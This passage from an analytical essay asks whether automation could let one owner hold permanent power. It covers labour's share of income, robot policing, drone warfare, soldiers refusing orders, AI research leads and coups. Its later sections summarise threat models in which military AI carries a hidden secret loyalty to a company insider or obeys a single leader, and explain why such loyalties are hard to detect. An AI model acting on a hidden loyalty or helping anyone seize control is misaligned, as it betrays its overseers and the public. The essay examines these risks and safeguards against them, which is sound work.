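Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that the case for a rise in capital's share of income is much stronger than the case for a rise to 100%. Unless labour becomes worthless, the share can reach 100% only if capital grows without limit, so its return must always cover depreciation and still reward savers for waiting. Scarce land or energy could prevent that, and so could fast progress, because it makes last year's computers obsolete and investors need compensation for the loss. Albrecht thinks capital's share could stop at 60 or 70%.

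He is right that Trammell and Patel move quickly from easy substitution to the extreme case. But he claims that labour's marginal product falls to zero if machines are perfect substitutes for people, and this needn't happen. In Korinek and Suh's model, machines and people are perfect substitutes after full automation, yet an hour of work still earns as much as the machine that could replace it. Labour's share of income shrinks because the number of machines grows.

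Workers' bargaining power depends less on their share of income than on the work they do to earn it. Workers who get 30% of income have a great deal of leverage if they earn it because nobody else can repair the power grid, but very little if they earn it by singing at weddings.

### What the figures show so far

There is no sign yet that people have become dispensable, but the usual figures on automation would be unlikely to show it if they had. IZA World of Labor cites an estimate that computers put about 47% of US employment at risk, but this counts jobs that machines might take, not jobs they have taken. Labour's share of income isn't a good guide either, because it fell in 26 of 30 OECD countries between 1990 and 2009, long before current AI systems. Trammell and Patel report that capital's share has risen recently, to as much as 44% in the US nonfarm business sector, but this doesn't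 show what would happen if the remaining workers stopped working.

Strikes are a more direct test of bargaining power. In October 2024, when ports on the US East and Gulf coasts couldn't run without dockworkers, a three-day strike won the workers a 62% pay rise over six years, followed by limits on port automation.

### The intelligence curse

Even governments with no need to fear strikes have had a selfish reason to look after their people, because educated and healthy workers produce more and pay more tax. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine argue that AI will remove this reason. They compare governments and companies that get their revenue from AI to states that get theirs from oil. In their view, once revenue comes from machines, powerful actors will stop spending on schools or support for the unemployed because it brings no return.

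The record of oil states supports a moderate version of this argument, but it describes the loss of only one of the motives governments have to provide for people. Pensioners mostly don't work, yet pensions are among the largest items of public spending in most rich countries, partly because pensioners vote. In his replies to *The benevolence of the butcher*, Christiano doubts that American democracy survives mainly because labour gets 60% of income rather than 0%. The post's author answers that institutions might last for a while out of inertia, until those in charge notice that they can ignore people without consequences.

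Voters might become more demanding. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggests that people who oppose wealth taxes today because they think growth needs capitalists may be more willing to tax plutocrats who no longer work and who live for ever. Trammell and Patel agree that redistribution should get easier in one respect, since there would be no hard work left for it to discourage. This assumes that elections still decide who commands the police and the army. The intelligence curse is therefore weakest in a working democracy and strongest under a ruler who already has a monopoly of force and can decide how much a pensioner's vote counts.

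### Who would buy the products?

Even if nobody earned a wage, the owner could stay rich without paying people to be his customers. If he gives people $100 to spend in his shops, he has given away $100 worth of goods. He would be richer if he kept the goods, or used the same machines to make something he wanted.

Businesses that sell cheap food and phones to the public would shrink. The robots and energy they had used would go into whatever the owners want, such as palaces, rockets, medical research or more robots. Building robots alone could absorb most of the economy. Korinek and Suh's formula for saving after full automation, with the values they use in their simulations, implies that 56% of output goes into building and replacing machines. Several owners could trade with one another, and a single owner wouldn't need to sell anything.

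A sudden wave of layoffs could still cause a slump that hurts owners, especially if it comes while their firms depend on mass markets. That gives them a reason to support incomes during the transition, but not afterwards.

### Could the owner afford to support everyone?

If growth lasts, one mildly generous owner of the automated economy could quite possibly keep the whole world out of poverty at little sacrifice. Supporting eight billion people at $5,000 a year each would cost $40 trillion, or roughly a third of world output today. If output then grew by 18% a year for thirty years, as in Korinek and Suh's simulation, the cost would fall to about a quarter of one per cent of output. This calculation is not a forecast, and it fails if limits on land or energy stop growth early. Farms and houses might then compete with solar panels for space, and feeding everyone would remain a real sacrifice.

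People have leverage over a ruler only if he loses something by refusing them, so his generosity doesn't give them any. A firm that cuts its engineers' pay may lose the engineers. An owner of automated production who halves everyone's allowance loses no output and keeps the money he saves. He can also stop paying anyone who criticises him, which makes the allowance a means of control. He may want people to love him, which would give them something to withhold, but only for as long as he wants it.

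Trammell and Patel suggest that people could keep real power without being useful, because the ability to destroy things may stay widespread after the ability to produce them no longer is. They give the example of a worker who threatens to release a virus unless the rich pay him, and hope that societies can find a milder way for people to keep enough power to demand a say. A commenter under their essay objects that biological weapons endanger people more than they endanger a state that runs on machines, and that if such threats worked, a large free population would be a liability that rulers would want to reduce. The second objection is harder to answer than the first. The first is weaker if the ruler is human, since a virus could kill him too, though he could isolate himself better than his subjects could.

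## Whether machines can replace soldiers and police

A ruler who no longer needs people's work still has to stop them from taking his machines. Until now, rulers have had to rely on soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. The second premise of the argument for permanence is that machines will replace these soldiers and police.

Soldiers and police do at least seven jobs: they watch people, identify the ones they want, guard places, make arrests, kill, hold territory, and keep their own force supplied and repaired. Machines have progressed much further on some of these jobs than on others. Most of the evidence on the military jobs comes from Ukraine, where a shortage of soldiers has pushed the army to use robots. The evidence on police robots is thinner, and some of it comes from the companies that make them.

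### Watching and identifying

Surveillance used to require a large staff. In 1989 the East German secret police had about 90,000 employees and well over 150,000 informers in a country of 16 million. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) point out that AI has sharply reduced the money and labour surveillance requires. They examined six systems already in use, including a Chinese platform that pools data on the residents of Xinjiang and flags people for the police, a facial-recognition network in Moscow, facial-recognition vans in Britain and number-plate readers in the United States. They found features that help with repression, such as pooled government data and weak oversight, in democracies as well as autocracies.

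Software is worse at deciding who is dangerous. Suppose a city of a million people contains 1,000 organisers of a banned movement, and a program can tell organisers from everyone else with 95% accuracy. It will flag 950 of the organisers, along with almost 50,000 other people. Programs that match a face to a photograph do much better than 95%, but working out who is an organiser takes judgement. Somebody then has to check the list, unless the ruler is willing to punish everyone on it. Punishing them all would frighten people, but it would also give them less reason to obey, since obeying would no longer keep them safe.

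### Guarding and arresting

In May 2026 the Chinese city of Hangzhou put 15 robots on traffic duty. They work from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m. without remote control and politely warn riders who have no helmet, according to The Standard's *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026). They carry no guns. Enforcement is left to people, so a human officer has to deal with any rider who ignores the warning (Popa, *China’s robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you*, 2026). Police figures in LaPresse's *Cina, i robot vigili urbani diventano sempre più "intelligenti"* (2026) suggest that the robots have cut the pressure on officers at main junctions by 30 to 50% during rush hour. The manufacturer counts nearly 50 such robots across about eight cities and expects almost 200 by the end of the year, in a country with roughly two million police officers.

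Police use other robots for patrol. NDTV Profit's *Robots Join China's Police Force* (2026) describes a robot police station in Bantian, part of Shenzhen, with humanoids, robot dogs, drones and self-driving patrol cars. The authorities say the robots will assist officers rather than replace them. In Dublin, Ohio, police retired a car-park patrol robot after less than a year in which it produced no arrests or citations, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… cop out*. That is a slightly unfair test, because a patrol that deterred all crime would also produce none.

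Arrest looks like the hardest of the seven jobs. An officer has to overpower somebody who may resist, often indoors, without killing them, and none of these robots attempts it. The closest example is from the war in Ukraine, where The Straits Times' *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'* reports that at least two Russian soldiers have surrendered to the ground robots of a single Ukrainian unit. But those soldiers could expect to die if they didn't surrender. If a crowd of civilians sits down in the road and refuses to move, the commander of an armed robot can shoot them, wait, or send drones to drop tear gas, which might clear the road but would leave nobody in custody.

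### Killing

Of the work that soldiers and police do, machines have taken over killing the most. The Kyiv Independent's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (2026) cites Ukrainian figures that drones caused 32,739 of the 46,230 Russian casualties in September 2026, or about 70%. Ukraine has reasons to exaggerate its successes, but Dagens' *Report states that one kind of weapon is responsible* cites a similar estimate from Latvian intelligence, that drones cause 70 to 80% of casualties on both sides.

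Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, told The Economist that his units cause more than a third of Russian losses with 2% of Ukraine's military personnel, according to Dagens' *Up to 9 out of 10 Russian soldiers killed before even reaching* (2026). If so, each member of the drone forces causes about 25 times as many losses as each other member of the armed forces. This overstates the drone units' advantage, since the others include cooks, clerks and drivers. Still, it suggests that a ruler could get much of the benefit of a robot army long before robots could fight alone, if he could find, vet and pay a fairly small number of loyal operators.

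Jamming gives armies a strong reason to make drones more independent, because a drone that relies on its pilot is wasted once it loses contact. UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* explains that a pilot can guide a drone to the right area and leave it to find the target by itself if the link fails. One expert in the article doesn't expect operators to disappear even in the medium term. A drone that flies 200 kilometres alone may malfunction on the way and threaten civilians or its own side.

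Some weapons may already meet the Red Cross's definition of an autonomous weapon, which is one that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit* (2026) describes a Russian strike on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia that killed three civilians in July 2026. According to a New York Times investigation, operators sent the drone to the station and its software then chose what to hit, probably the propane tanks. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will end human targeting completely, and the incentives do seem to favour that. In this strike, though, people still chose the petrol station, and one of them could have refused to send the drone.

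### Holding ground and keeping the force running

In late 2025, a single remote-controlled ground robot with a machine gun held a position on the Ukrainian front for 45 days, according to officers cited in *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* (Kirichenko, 2026). It needed maintenance and fresh ammunition every 48 hours. News Anyway's *Ukraine Ground Robots Build Operational Endurance as Mission Count Surges* (2026) reports two later cases in which robots attacked. President Zelensky said in April 2026 that drones and ground robots had captured an enemy position without infantry. In early May, National Guard troops near Kupiansk used robots to clear a fortified position without sending a soldier onto the battlefield.

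These are still exceptions. The Straits Times notes that ground robots struggle with obstacles and can't clear a building or a trench the way infantry can. Andrii Biletskyi, whose corps runs the robots in that report, wants to replace about a third of his frontline troops with robots by the end of 2026. Even he, a robot enthusiast, thinks they could replace at most half of the infantry for now, according to Главред's *Забрать треть пехоты с фронта*, a Russian-language news report.

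A few people can nevertheless hold a lot of ground. Livingstone (2026) reports in *'We don't have infantry'* that in some sectors no more than 12 soldiers defend 5 to 10 kilometres of front. They use drones, mines and artillery in a zone where almost anything that moves is a target. That zone is very different from a city full of civilians.

Supply has changed fastest. Ukrainian ground robots completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, most of them deliveries, up from 7,511 in January, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). Kirichenko cites a BBC report that robots were bringing up to 90% of the supplies to front-line positions around Pokrovsk in late 2025. But the robots mostly cover the last and most dangerous part of the journey, and people usually steer them. UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using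 an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026) describes what Ukrainian soldiers call the first combat mission by an AI-driven ground robot. The robot travelled nearly 20 kilometres without an operator's intervention, but only after soldiers had scanned the route with a laser. Robots also still depend on mechanics in workshops along the front for repairs.

Ukraine has turned to robots partly because so many people will not fight. According to Livingstone, its defence minister said in January 2026 that about 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave and around two million men were evading mobilisation. Even a government with wide public support can run short of people willing to serve, and it will then look for machines to use instead.

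### Orders refused and orders obeyed

A single desertion weakens an army a little, but a ruler is in much more danger when whole units refuse orders at once. Whether they refuse depends heavily on what each officer expects the others to do.

The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that the outcome of a coup depends on what officers expect one another to do. He draws on data on coup attempts worldwide from 1950 to 2000 and interviews with participants in Ghanaian coups. Suppose an army has ten brigades, and each commander wants above all to avoid a civil war and end up on the winning side. If they all expect the others to join the plotters, they all join and the coup succeeds with little fighting, but if they all expect the others to stay loyal, it collapses, even though their opinions of the government may be the same in both cases. Plotters therefore hurry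 to a broadcasting station to announce that they have already won. The announcement may be false at first, but it comes true if enough officers think that the others believe it. Singh found that coups led by top generals succeed more often than those led by junior officers, which he attributes to the generals' greater ability to shape these expectations.

An officer with orders to fire on a crowd is in a similar position. If the other units obey, the government will probably survive and court-martial him if he refuses. If they refuse and he fires, the next government may try him for murder.

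In Moscow in August 1991, the heads of the Soviet army, the KGB and the interior ministry detained Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday home and sent tanks into the capital. They formally commanded nearly every armed unit in the country. But they failed to arrest Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, and state television showed him defying them from the top of a tank. The coup's official leader gave a press conference with visibly shaking hands. Singh argues that the plotters wasted every advantage by failing to make their victory look certain. When they planned an assault on the parliament building, where a large crowd surrounded Yeltsin, officers of the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to take part and several generals held back. Three civilians died during the night in a clash with armoured vehicles, and the defence minister withdrew the troops the next day.

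In Beijing in 1989, the same thing at first seemed possible. When the government declared martial law in May, crowds blocked the army's trucks and talked to the soldiers, who eventually pulled back. General Xu Qinxian, the commander of the 38th Group Army, refused to lead his men against the protesters. The authorities arrested him, gave his command to someone else and later imprisoned him. On the night of 3 June, soldiers from his own army and units from other parts of the country shot their way into the city. Estimates of the dead range from a few hundred to several thousand.

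Xu's refusal failed because too few other commanders joined him. Human soldiers are therefore a less reliable check on rulers than the Moscow case alone would suggest. But a ruler who is about to give such an order can't be certain whether enough commanders will refuse, and this doubt gives him a reason to compromise first.

### What automation would take away

*Gradual Disempowerment* says that the danger of a coup limits governments, and so, separately, does the ability of organisations and individuals to refuse orders. Replacing people with machines would remove that ability. AI systems that a government can control won't challenge its authority out of personal conviction or build power bases of their own. Whether the machines would stay obedient is a separate problem. The paper also says that governments might automate their forces without wanting tyranny, because machines could be cheaper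 and more consistent than people, and a state that kept relying on people could fall behind its rivals.

Soldiers' refusal to obey orders could lose much of its power well before machines replace every soldier. Suppose a ruler needs six of his ten brigades to put down a revolt. If all ten are human, five refusals are enough to stop him. If robots do the work of five brigades, he needs only one of the remaining five to obey. Each human commander can see this and will expect his own refusal to achieve nothing, which makes him more likely to obey.

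In late 2026, all seven jobs still involve people who can refuse. The table lists these people and what would make them unnecessary.

| Job | People who could still refuse | What would make them unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| Watching | Technicians who run the systems | Software that maintains itself |
| Identifying | Officers who check the names it produces | Much better judgement, or a ruler who accepts the errors |
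| Guarding | Officers who answer the robot's call | Armed robots that can act on an alarm |
| Arresting | Almost every officer involved | Robots that can overpower someone without killing them |
| Killing | Drone pilots and launch crews | Drones that launch themselves and choose targets |
| Holding territory | Infantry and remote operators | Robots that can search a building |
| Supply and repair | Mechanics, drivers and factory workers | Automated workshops and factories |

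The last row ties the second premise to the first, since a ruler whose drones need human mechanics still depends on labour.

Keeping a person in the chain does not guarantee that they will ever refuse. Sania and colleagues found that careless use can make human oversight meaningless. One of the six systems they examined is Lavender, which the Israeli army has used to help pick targets in Gaza. In 2024 the magazine +972, citing Israeli intelligence officers, reported that some of them had spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike. The army disputes that account. If it is accurate, those officers could have refused to approve a strike but had hardly any time to find a reason to.

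### Cameras and protest

A ruler who can keep crowds from forming doesn't need to order anyone to shoot at them. The best evidence that AI helps with this comes from China. Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, collected 9,267 reports of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and searched almost three million government contracts for purchases of facial-recognition systems. Local police bought more of these systems in the months after unrest in their area.

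It is harder to tell whether the cameras then reduced protest, because the places that bought many of them were already different from those that didn't. To account for this, Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which affects how many people turn out to protest but is unrelated to local politics. They found that similarly good protest weather led to less protest where the police had bought more facial recognition than where they had bought less.

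This is a clever design, but it relies on news reports, and a government that suppresses protests may also suppress news of them. It also mostly measures the small, local protests that are common in China. In November 2022, people in many Chinese cities demonstrated against the Covid lockdowns in streets full of cameras. The police later used phone data and facial recognition to trace some of the protesters. The government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks, though the spread of the virus and the state of the economy gave it other reasons to.

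Protest has also become less successful worldwide. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), by the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, covers more than 600 mass campaigns since 1900 that tried to bring down a government or win independence. About half of the nonviolent campaigns and about a quarter of the violent ones succeeded. The nonviolent success rate reached 65% in the 1990s but has been below 34% since 2010. Only 8% of violent campaigns have succeeded since 2010.

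Chenoweth attributes the fall more to changes in the movements themselves than to surveillance. In the 1990s, the average nonviolent campaign drew 2.7% of the population at its peak, but after 2010 it drew only 1.3%. Recent movements have also relied more on street demonstrations, which people can organise quickly online, and less on strikes and other kinds of non-cooperation that take longer to prepare. Governments have also learned tactics such as provoking protesters into violence. People still did nearly all the policing during this period, so the fall is not evidence about the effect of using robots.

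Chenoweth's figures put *p*, the chance that a revolt succeeds, between 8 and 34% for campaigns actually launched since 2010, which gives a rough idea of how much there is left to lose. Chenoweth's earlier research with Maria Stephan found that a campaign is much more likely to win if members of the security forces change sides. Full automation would remove both that route to victory and the option of striking, which recent movements have neglected.

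### Ruling people who do not consent

A robot army that won every battle might still be unable to govern the people it had beaten. In 2003 the United States and its allies took Baghdad in about three weeks and then spent years failing to pacify Iraq. Bombing can destroy a country's weapons, but it can't make people repair a pipeline or inform on their neighbours. A hostile population will produce little, and it can shelter insurgents who keep the occupier from producing anything itself.

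Insurgents don't need to be numerous or to hold useful jobs. From 2006, militants in the Niger Delta blew up pipelines and kidnapped oil workers, at times shutting down a quarter or more of Nigeria's oil production. In 2009 the government offered them an amnesty with monthly payments. In California in 2013, one or more gunmen fired at an electricity substation for less than twenty minutes, damaged 17 transformers and were never caught.

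An owner of robots could at least afford a very large garrison. The US Army's counterinsurgency manual of 2006 suggested at least 20 soldiers and police for every 1,000 residents, or a million for a country of 50 million people. At $50,000 each, a million robots would cost $50 billion, less than Britain spends on defence in a year. If they needed attention every 48 hours, like the machine-gun robot in Ukraine, someone or something would have to service half a million of them a day. In a fully automated economy that might not be a problem. But a large part of a garrison's work is searching houses, making arrests and getting people to talk. Robots are bad at searches and arrests, and may be no better at getting people to talk.

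The usual reply is that the owner doesn't need to do that work. An ordinary occupier wants taxes and labour, so he has to govern the towns where people live. Under full automation the owner wants only mines, power stations, factories and the routes between them, and he can leave everyone else alone. He could also design his economy to be easy to defend, for example by putting solar panels next to each factory instead of running power lines across hostile country. He could then guard it with far fewer robots.

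But the owner has to keep people away from those sites, and some of those people may have their own drones. If those drones could reach 20 kilometres, as they do in Ukraine, protecting a single mine by clearing the land around it would mean emptying about 1,250 square kilometres. At England's population density, more than half a million people would live in that area. In the Pilbara, the desert region that produces most of Australia's iron ore, fewer than 200 would. The owner might be able to shoot the drones down instead, but he would still have to tell saboteurs from farmers on every road to the site.

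The war in Ukraine suggests that machines are much better at making an area deadly to everyone than at telling apart the people in it. If that remains true, an owner who wants secure sites in populated places without the residents' consent may have to expel or kill them. He would also have less reason to spare them, because full automation would remove his need for their labour. That need was a weak protection even in the past. In 1904 Theodor Leutwein, the governor of German South West Africa, opposed calls to exterminate the Herero partly because the colony needed them as labourers. The general who took over the campaign from him issued an extermination order that October, and most of the Herero died.

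The occupation objection is therefore strongest against an owner who wants something from the population or is unwilling to commit large-scale atrocities. It also assumes that insurgents can hide and get weapons under constant surveillance. The reply is strongest if the valuable sites are few and remote and machines can do the repairs. Where people live close to those sites, the reply holds only if robots can police them individually or the owner is ruthless enough to remove them.

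He could also pay them to leave the sites alone, as Nigeria did, and in a rich automated economy this might cost him very little. The people he paid would keep some leverage, because he would lose something if he stopped paying. If he had to keep paying because he couldn't stop the sabotage, he would not have a monopoly of force over that territory. He would have one if he drove everyone out, but there would be nobody left there to rule.

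## How control of automation could fall to a single owner

Robots that never disobey would give one person a monopoly of force only if they all took orders from that person. At present, rival companies and governments control the world's most capable machines. The third premise of the argument for permanence is that one actor could come to control them all, which might happen in three main ways. A company or government could get so far ahead in AI research that nobody else catches up. A country could grow so much faster than the others that it eventually produces almost everything. Or someone could take over the automated forces of an existing state.

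### A runaway lead in AI research

AI companies already use their models to help build the next ones. If the models could do all of this work, a small lead might become a large one. Suppose two companies do equally good research, but one is four months ahead. When the leader's AI systems take over the research, its work speeds up tenfold. The follower reaches the same point four months later and speeds up too. It is still four months behind on the calendar, but by then the leader has made progress that would have taken forty months at the old pace.

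Whether research would keep accelerating depends on how quickly good ideas run out. Let *r* be the number of times that software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so progress increases research effort. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before, but if *r* is below 1, each takes longer and the acceleration fades. A shortage of chips could also slow research, because AI researchers need computing power for their experiments as well as to run.

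*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar of the Oxford research group Forethought, gives two more reasons to expect fewer leading developers. The best models are expensive to train but cheap to provide to each additional customer, which tends to produce monopolies. Governments might merge AI projects into one for security reasons, and a US congressional commission has already called for a Manhattan Project for AI. A developer with a large lead could then prolong it by buying up chips, sabotaging rivals or lobbying for restrictions on them.

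This narrowing hasn't happened yet at the very top. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar noted in April 2025 that only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the rankings on one difficult science test. The same three companies' best models hold the top three places in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (17 November 2026).

### How long leads last

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from more than 50 tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the top score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Seventeen other models took the lead between then and June 2026. Each held it for less than 100 days, and the median lead was about seven weeks.

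These figures count models rather than companies. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and then OpenAI's o1 led for another 98, so the company was ahead for more than six months in a row. But Epoch counts any increase in the top score as a change of leader, even if it is within the margin of error.

The lead in AI was still changing hands in late 2026. In October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch's index, with Google's newest model a little behind (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, five points above the previous record (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). On Artificial Analysis's separate index, it overtook a Google model (PYMNTS, *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*). Companies can also lead in one field and trail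 in another. When GPT-6 Astra took first place overall, it set a record in mathematics but trailed an Anthropic model in software engineering (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, show how long a capability takes to spread beyond the leading companies. In October 2025, Epoch AI put them three months behind the best closed models on average. For the first months of 2026, it found a lag of four months, or eight points on its index. At that rate, Fable 5.2's five-point lead equaled about two and a half months.

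The lag is longer in cybersecurity, which matters more for seizing power. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten. The institute treats the gap as time for defenders to prepare. Private tests, which developers can't train their models for, show a wider gap than public ones.

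None of these figures looks like a runaway lead, but they might not show one in time. They mostly cover released models, and Forethought points out that companies use new models internally for months before releasing them. A company whose AI had begun to improve itself quickly would have good reason to keep it internal.

### Is AI research already speeding itself up?

AI companies report that their models do a growing share of AI research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and the figure relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is its first publicly released model to reach the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. In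 OpenAI's 2025 framework, that threshold roughly meant that the model helps researchers as much as if each had a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

But the share of the work that AI does is different from how much it speeds up research. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people took as long as before to do the rest, research would go about 35% faster (1/0.74). A four-month head start would then be worth about five and a half months of ordinary progress rather than forty. The gain could be larger if AI also ran useful experiments that people would never have had time for, or smaller if people had to spend longer checking its work.

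Some evidence also suggests that the models can't yet replace researchers. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Epoch's staff write articles and design charts as well as analysing data, so this is only indirect evidence about work inside an AI company. Fable 5.2 scored higher than the earlier trend predicted. Faster research would produce such a result, but Bogaart and colleagues point out that it is one data point. AI is probably speeding up AI research somewhat, but nobody outside the companies can tell whether *r* is above 1.

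### Who has the chips

AI chips are more concentrated than ideas, at least by country. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10% to China. Several companies own the American share, so no single firm has a monopoly, but they all operate under one government. That government could take control of most of the world's AI chips without invading another country.

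The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC makes most of those chips, mainly in Taiwan. Whoever controlled either company could deny new chips to everyone else. But the two companies are in different places, and ASML needs American light sources and German mirrors. So far, the concentrated supply chain has helped the United States and its allies act together against China more than it has helped any one of them act alone.

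Buying every existing chip would not create a lasting monopoly. Bogaart and colleagues report that additions to the world's AI computing capacity double every nine months. If the total grows at about the same rate, an actor who owned every chip today but none of the new ones would own half the total in nine months and a quarter in eighteen. To keep a monopoly, the actor would need to own the chip factories or have the power to stop them from selling to others.

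### Outgrowing everyone else

A country might become dominant through growth alone. Suppose an actor produces 20% of world output and grows by 30% a year while everyone else grows by 3%. It starts with a quarter as much output as the others combined, and after *T* years the ratio is

0.25 × (1.30/1.03)^*T*.

The actor's share of world output passes 50% after about six years and 99% after about 26. But if the others match its growth after five years, its share stops rising near 44%. The table shows the share it would reach with leads of different lengths.

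| Time before the others match its growth | Share of world output it reaches |
|---|---|
| 4 months | 21% |
| 1 year | 24% |
| 5 years | 44% |
| 10 years | 72% |
| 20 years | 96% |
| 26 years | 99% |

A four-month lead, equal to the recent lag of open-weight models, would hardly change an economy's share of world output at today's growth rates, but it could be enough for dominance if growth were much faster. An economy that produces 20% of world output has to double twice relative to the rest of the world to reach half, and between eight and nine times to reach 99%. If it doubled every two weeks relative to the rest, it would reach 99% in about four months.

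In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay that he calls speculative, Davidson argues that a lead could widen even if every country had the same technology. Today, a country can't quickly turn extra output into extra workers. With full automation it could build more robots, which would produce more output and so more robots, and growth might keep getting faster. He illustrates this with the formula

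*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is a country's starting output and *k* is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times output, so larger economies grow faster. Take two countries, one with twice the output of the other, and set *k* so that they begin by growing at 4% and 2% a year. The larger country's share of their combined output rises from 67% to 86% after 20 years and 96% after 24. After 25 years the formula makes its output infinite, so the formula must stop being accurate before then. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to make growth accelerate significantly.

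Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade freely grow more like one large economy. If the United States produced a quarter of world output and cut itself off, the other three-quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can leave the rest behind. Davidson thinks the United States could get there. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. (A quarter can't literally grow eightfold, but multiplying the ratio of American output to everyone else's by eight gives about 73%.)

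No country can make everything it needs, and without ASML the United States would have to reinvent much of the technology for making chips. Davidson doesn't think this is decisive. If a sudden end to trade cut every country's output to a third, a country with more than half of the total would still have more than half, and it could avoid most of the damage by withdrawing from trade gradually.

Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. Followers can buy a robot and take it apart, hire people who know how it works, or train their own models on the answers of the leader's models. Most of the world's factories and workers are also outside the leading country. American AI companies, for example, would make more money by helping German manufacturers use their existing factories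 than by waiting for new ones at home, and the advanced robots would then be in Germany. The leading country could forbid such deals, but its own companies would lose revenue and lobby against the ban. Davidson thinks the effort would most likely come from a group of allies extending today's restrictions on chip exports.

A group that excluded everyone else might not hold together. Davidson imagines a hundred people with equal shares of the world economy. Fifty-one of them could trade only with one another and leave the other 49 behind, but then 26 of the 51 could do the same. After seven rounds, only two people would be left. Anyone who expected this might refuse to join the first round. Davidson replies that a shared ideology could hold a group of countries together, and that a single country's government could forbid part of its economy to break away. The second reply is stronger, but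 it works only for a country that produces more than half of world output.

Davidson considers it unlikely but surprisingly plausible that a company could outgrow the rest of the world. In his example, a company with a monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of machines and buildings, against about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. If these could reproduce themselves once a month, the company would have $512 trillion after nine months. His estimate for the period just after AGI is closer to one doubling a year, so overtaking the rest of the world would take almost nine years. He later decided that faster doubling was more plausible if a burst of software progress came first. Even so, the company would need its government not to intervene while it built enough industry to equip an army.

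### Taking over a state's automated forces

Someone who captures an existing robot army doesn't have to build an industrial empire first. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that this could happen even in an established democracy, and that the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI companies. They describe three risk factors.

One way is through AI that its developers built to put a single leader's orders first. This could happen without a conspiracy. A head of state is often also the formal commander of the armed forces, so a demand that military robots obey him might sound reasonable. In wartime, the robots might be deployed in a hurry, before anyone had decided what they should do if he gave an illegal order. Robots that refuse illegal orders are also hard to design, because they have to judge which orders are illegal, and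 armies may not want to leave that judgment to a machine.

AI could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve the army or the government while serving someone else, most likely a senior figure at the company that built it. Forethought notes that current AI deceives users only in basic ways that are easy to discover, and that building in a secret loyalty would now take a lot of technical work that colleagues would probably notice. That protection would weaken if AI systems did the research and few people checked it. Detection methods should also improve, so it isn't clear whether hiding a loyalty would become easier than detecting one.

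The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to the most powerful AI. If a few people had far better help than everyone else with strategy, hacking and weapons design, they might not need the state to have robots already. A runaway research lead could give them this access. It would also make a hidden loyalty harder to find, because inspectors would have weaker AI than the people they were inspecting.

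Plotters might need only part of the army. Small forces have carried out successful coups when other units did not intervene, and plotters with robots would have much less need to persuade officers that the coup had already succeeded. A research lead of a few months, too short to make much difference in the growth table, could also be long enough for a coup.

But all three risk factors depend on AI far more capable than today's, and loyal or secretly loyal robots are dangerous only once a state relies on them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and to ensure that no one person commands enough of it to stage a coup. If four suppliers each provided a quarter of the robots, a hidden loyalty in one supplier's systems would affect only a quarter of the army. The limit on command is still needed because having several suppliers would not stop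 a president whom all the robots obeyed.

### One country or the whole world

A monopoly in one country is much easier to imagine than a worldwide one, and the three routes differ in which kind they could produce.

| Route | Monopoly in one country | Monopoly over the world |
|---|---|---|
| Runaway research lead | Possible, if the leader turns better AI into factories and armed robots before the state or a rival stops it | Possible, if the lead lasts until its industry or weapons surpass everyone else's |
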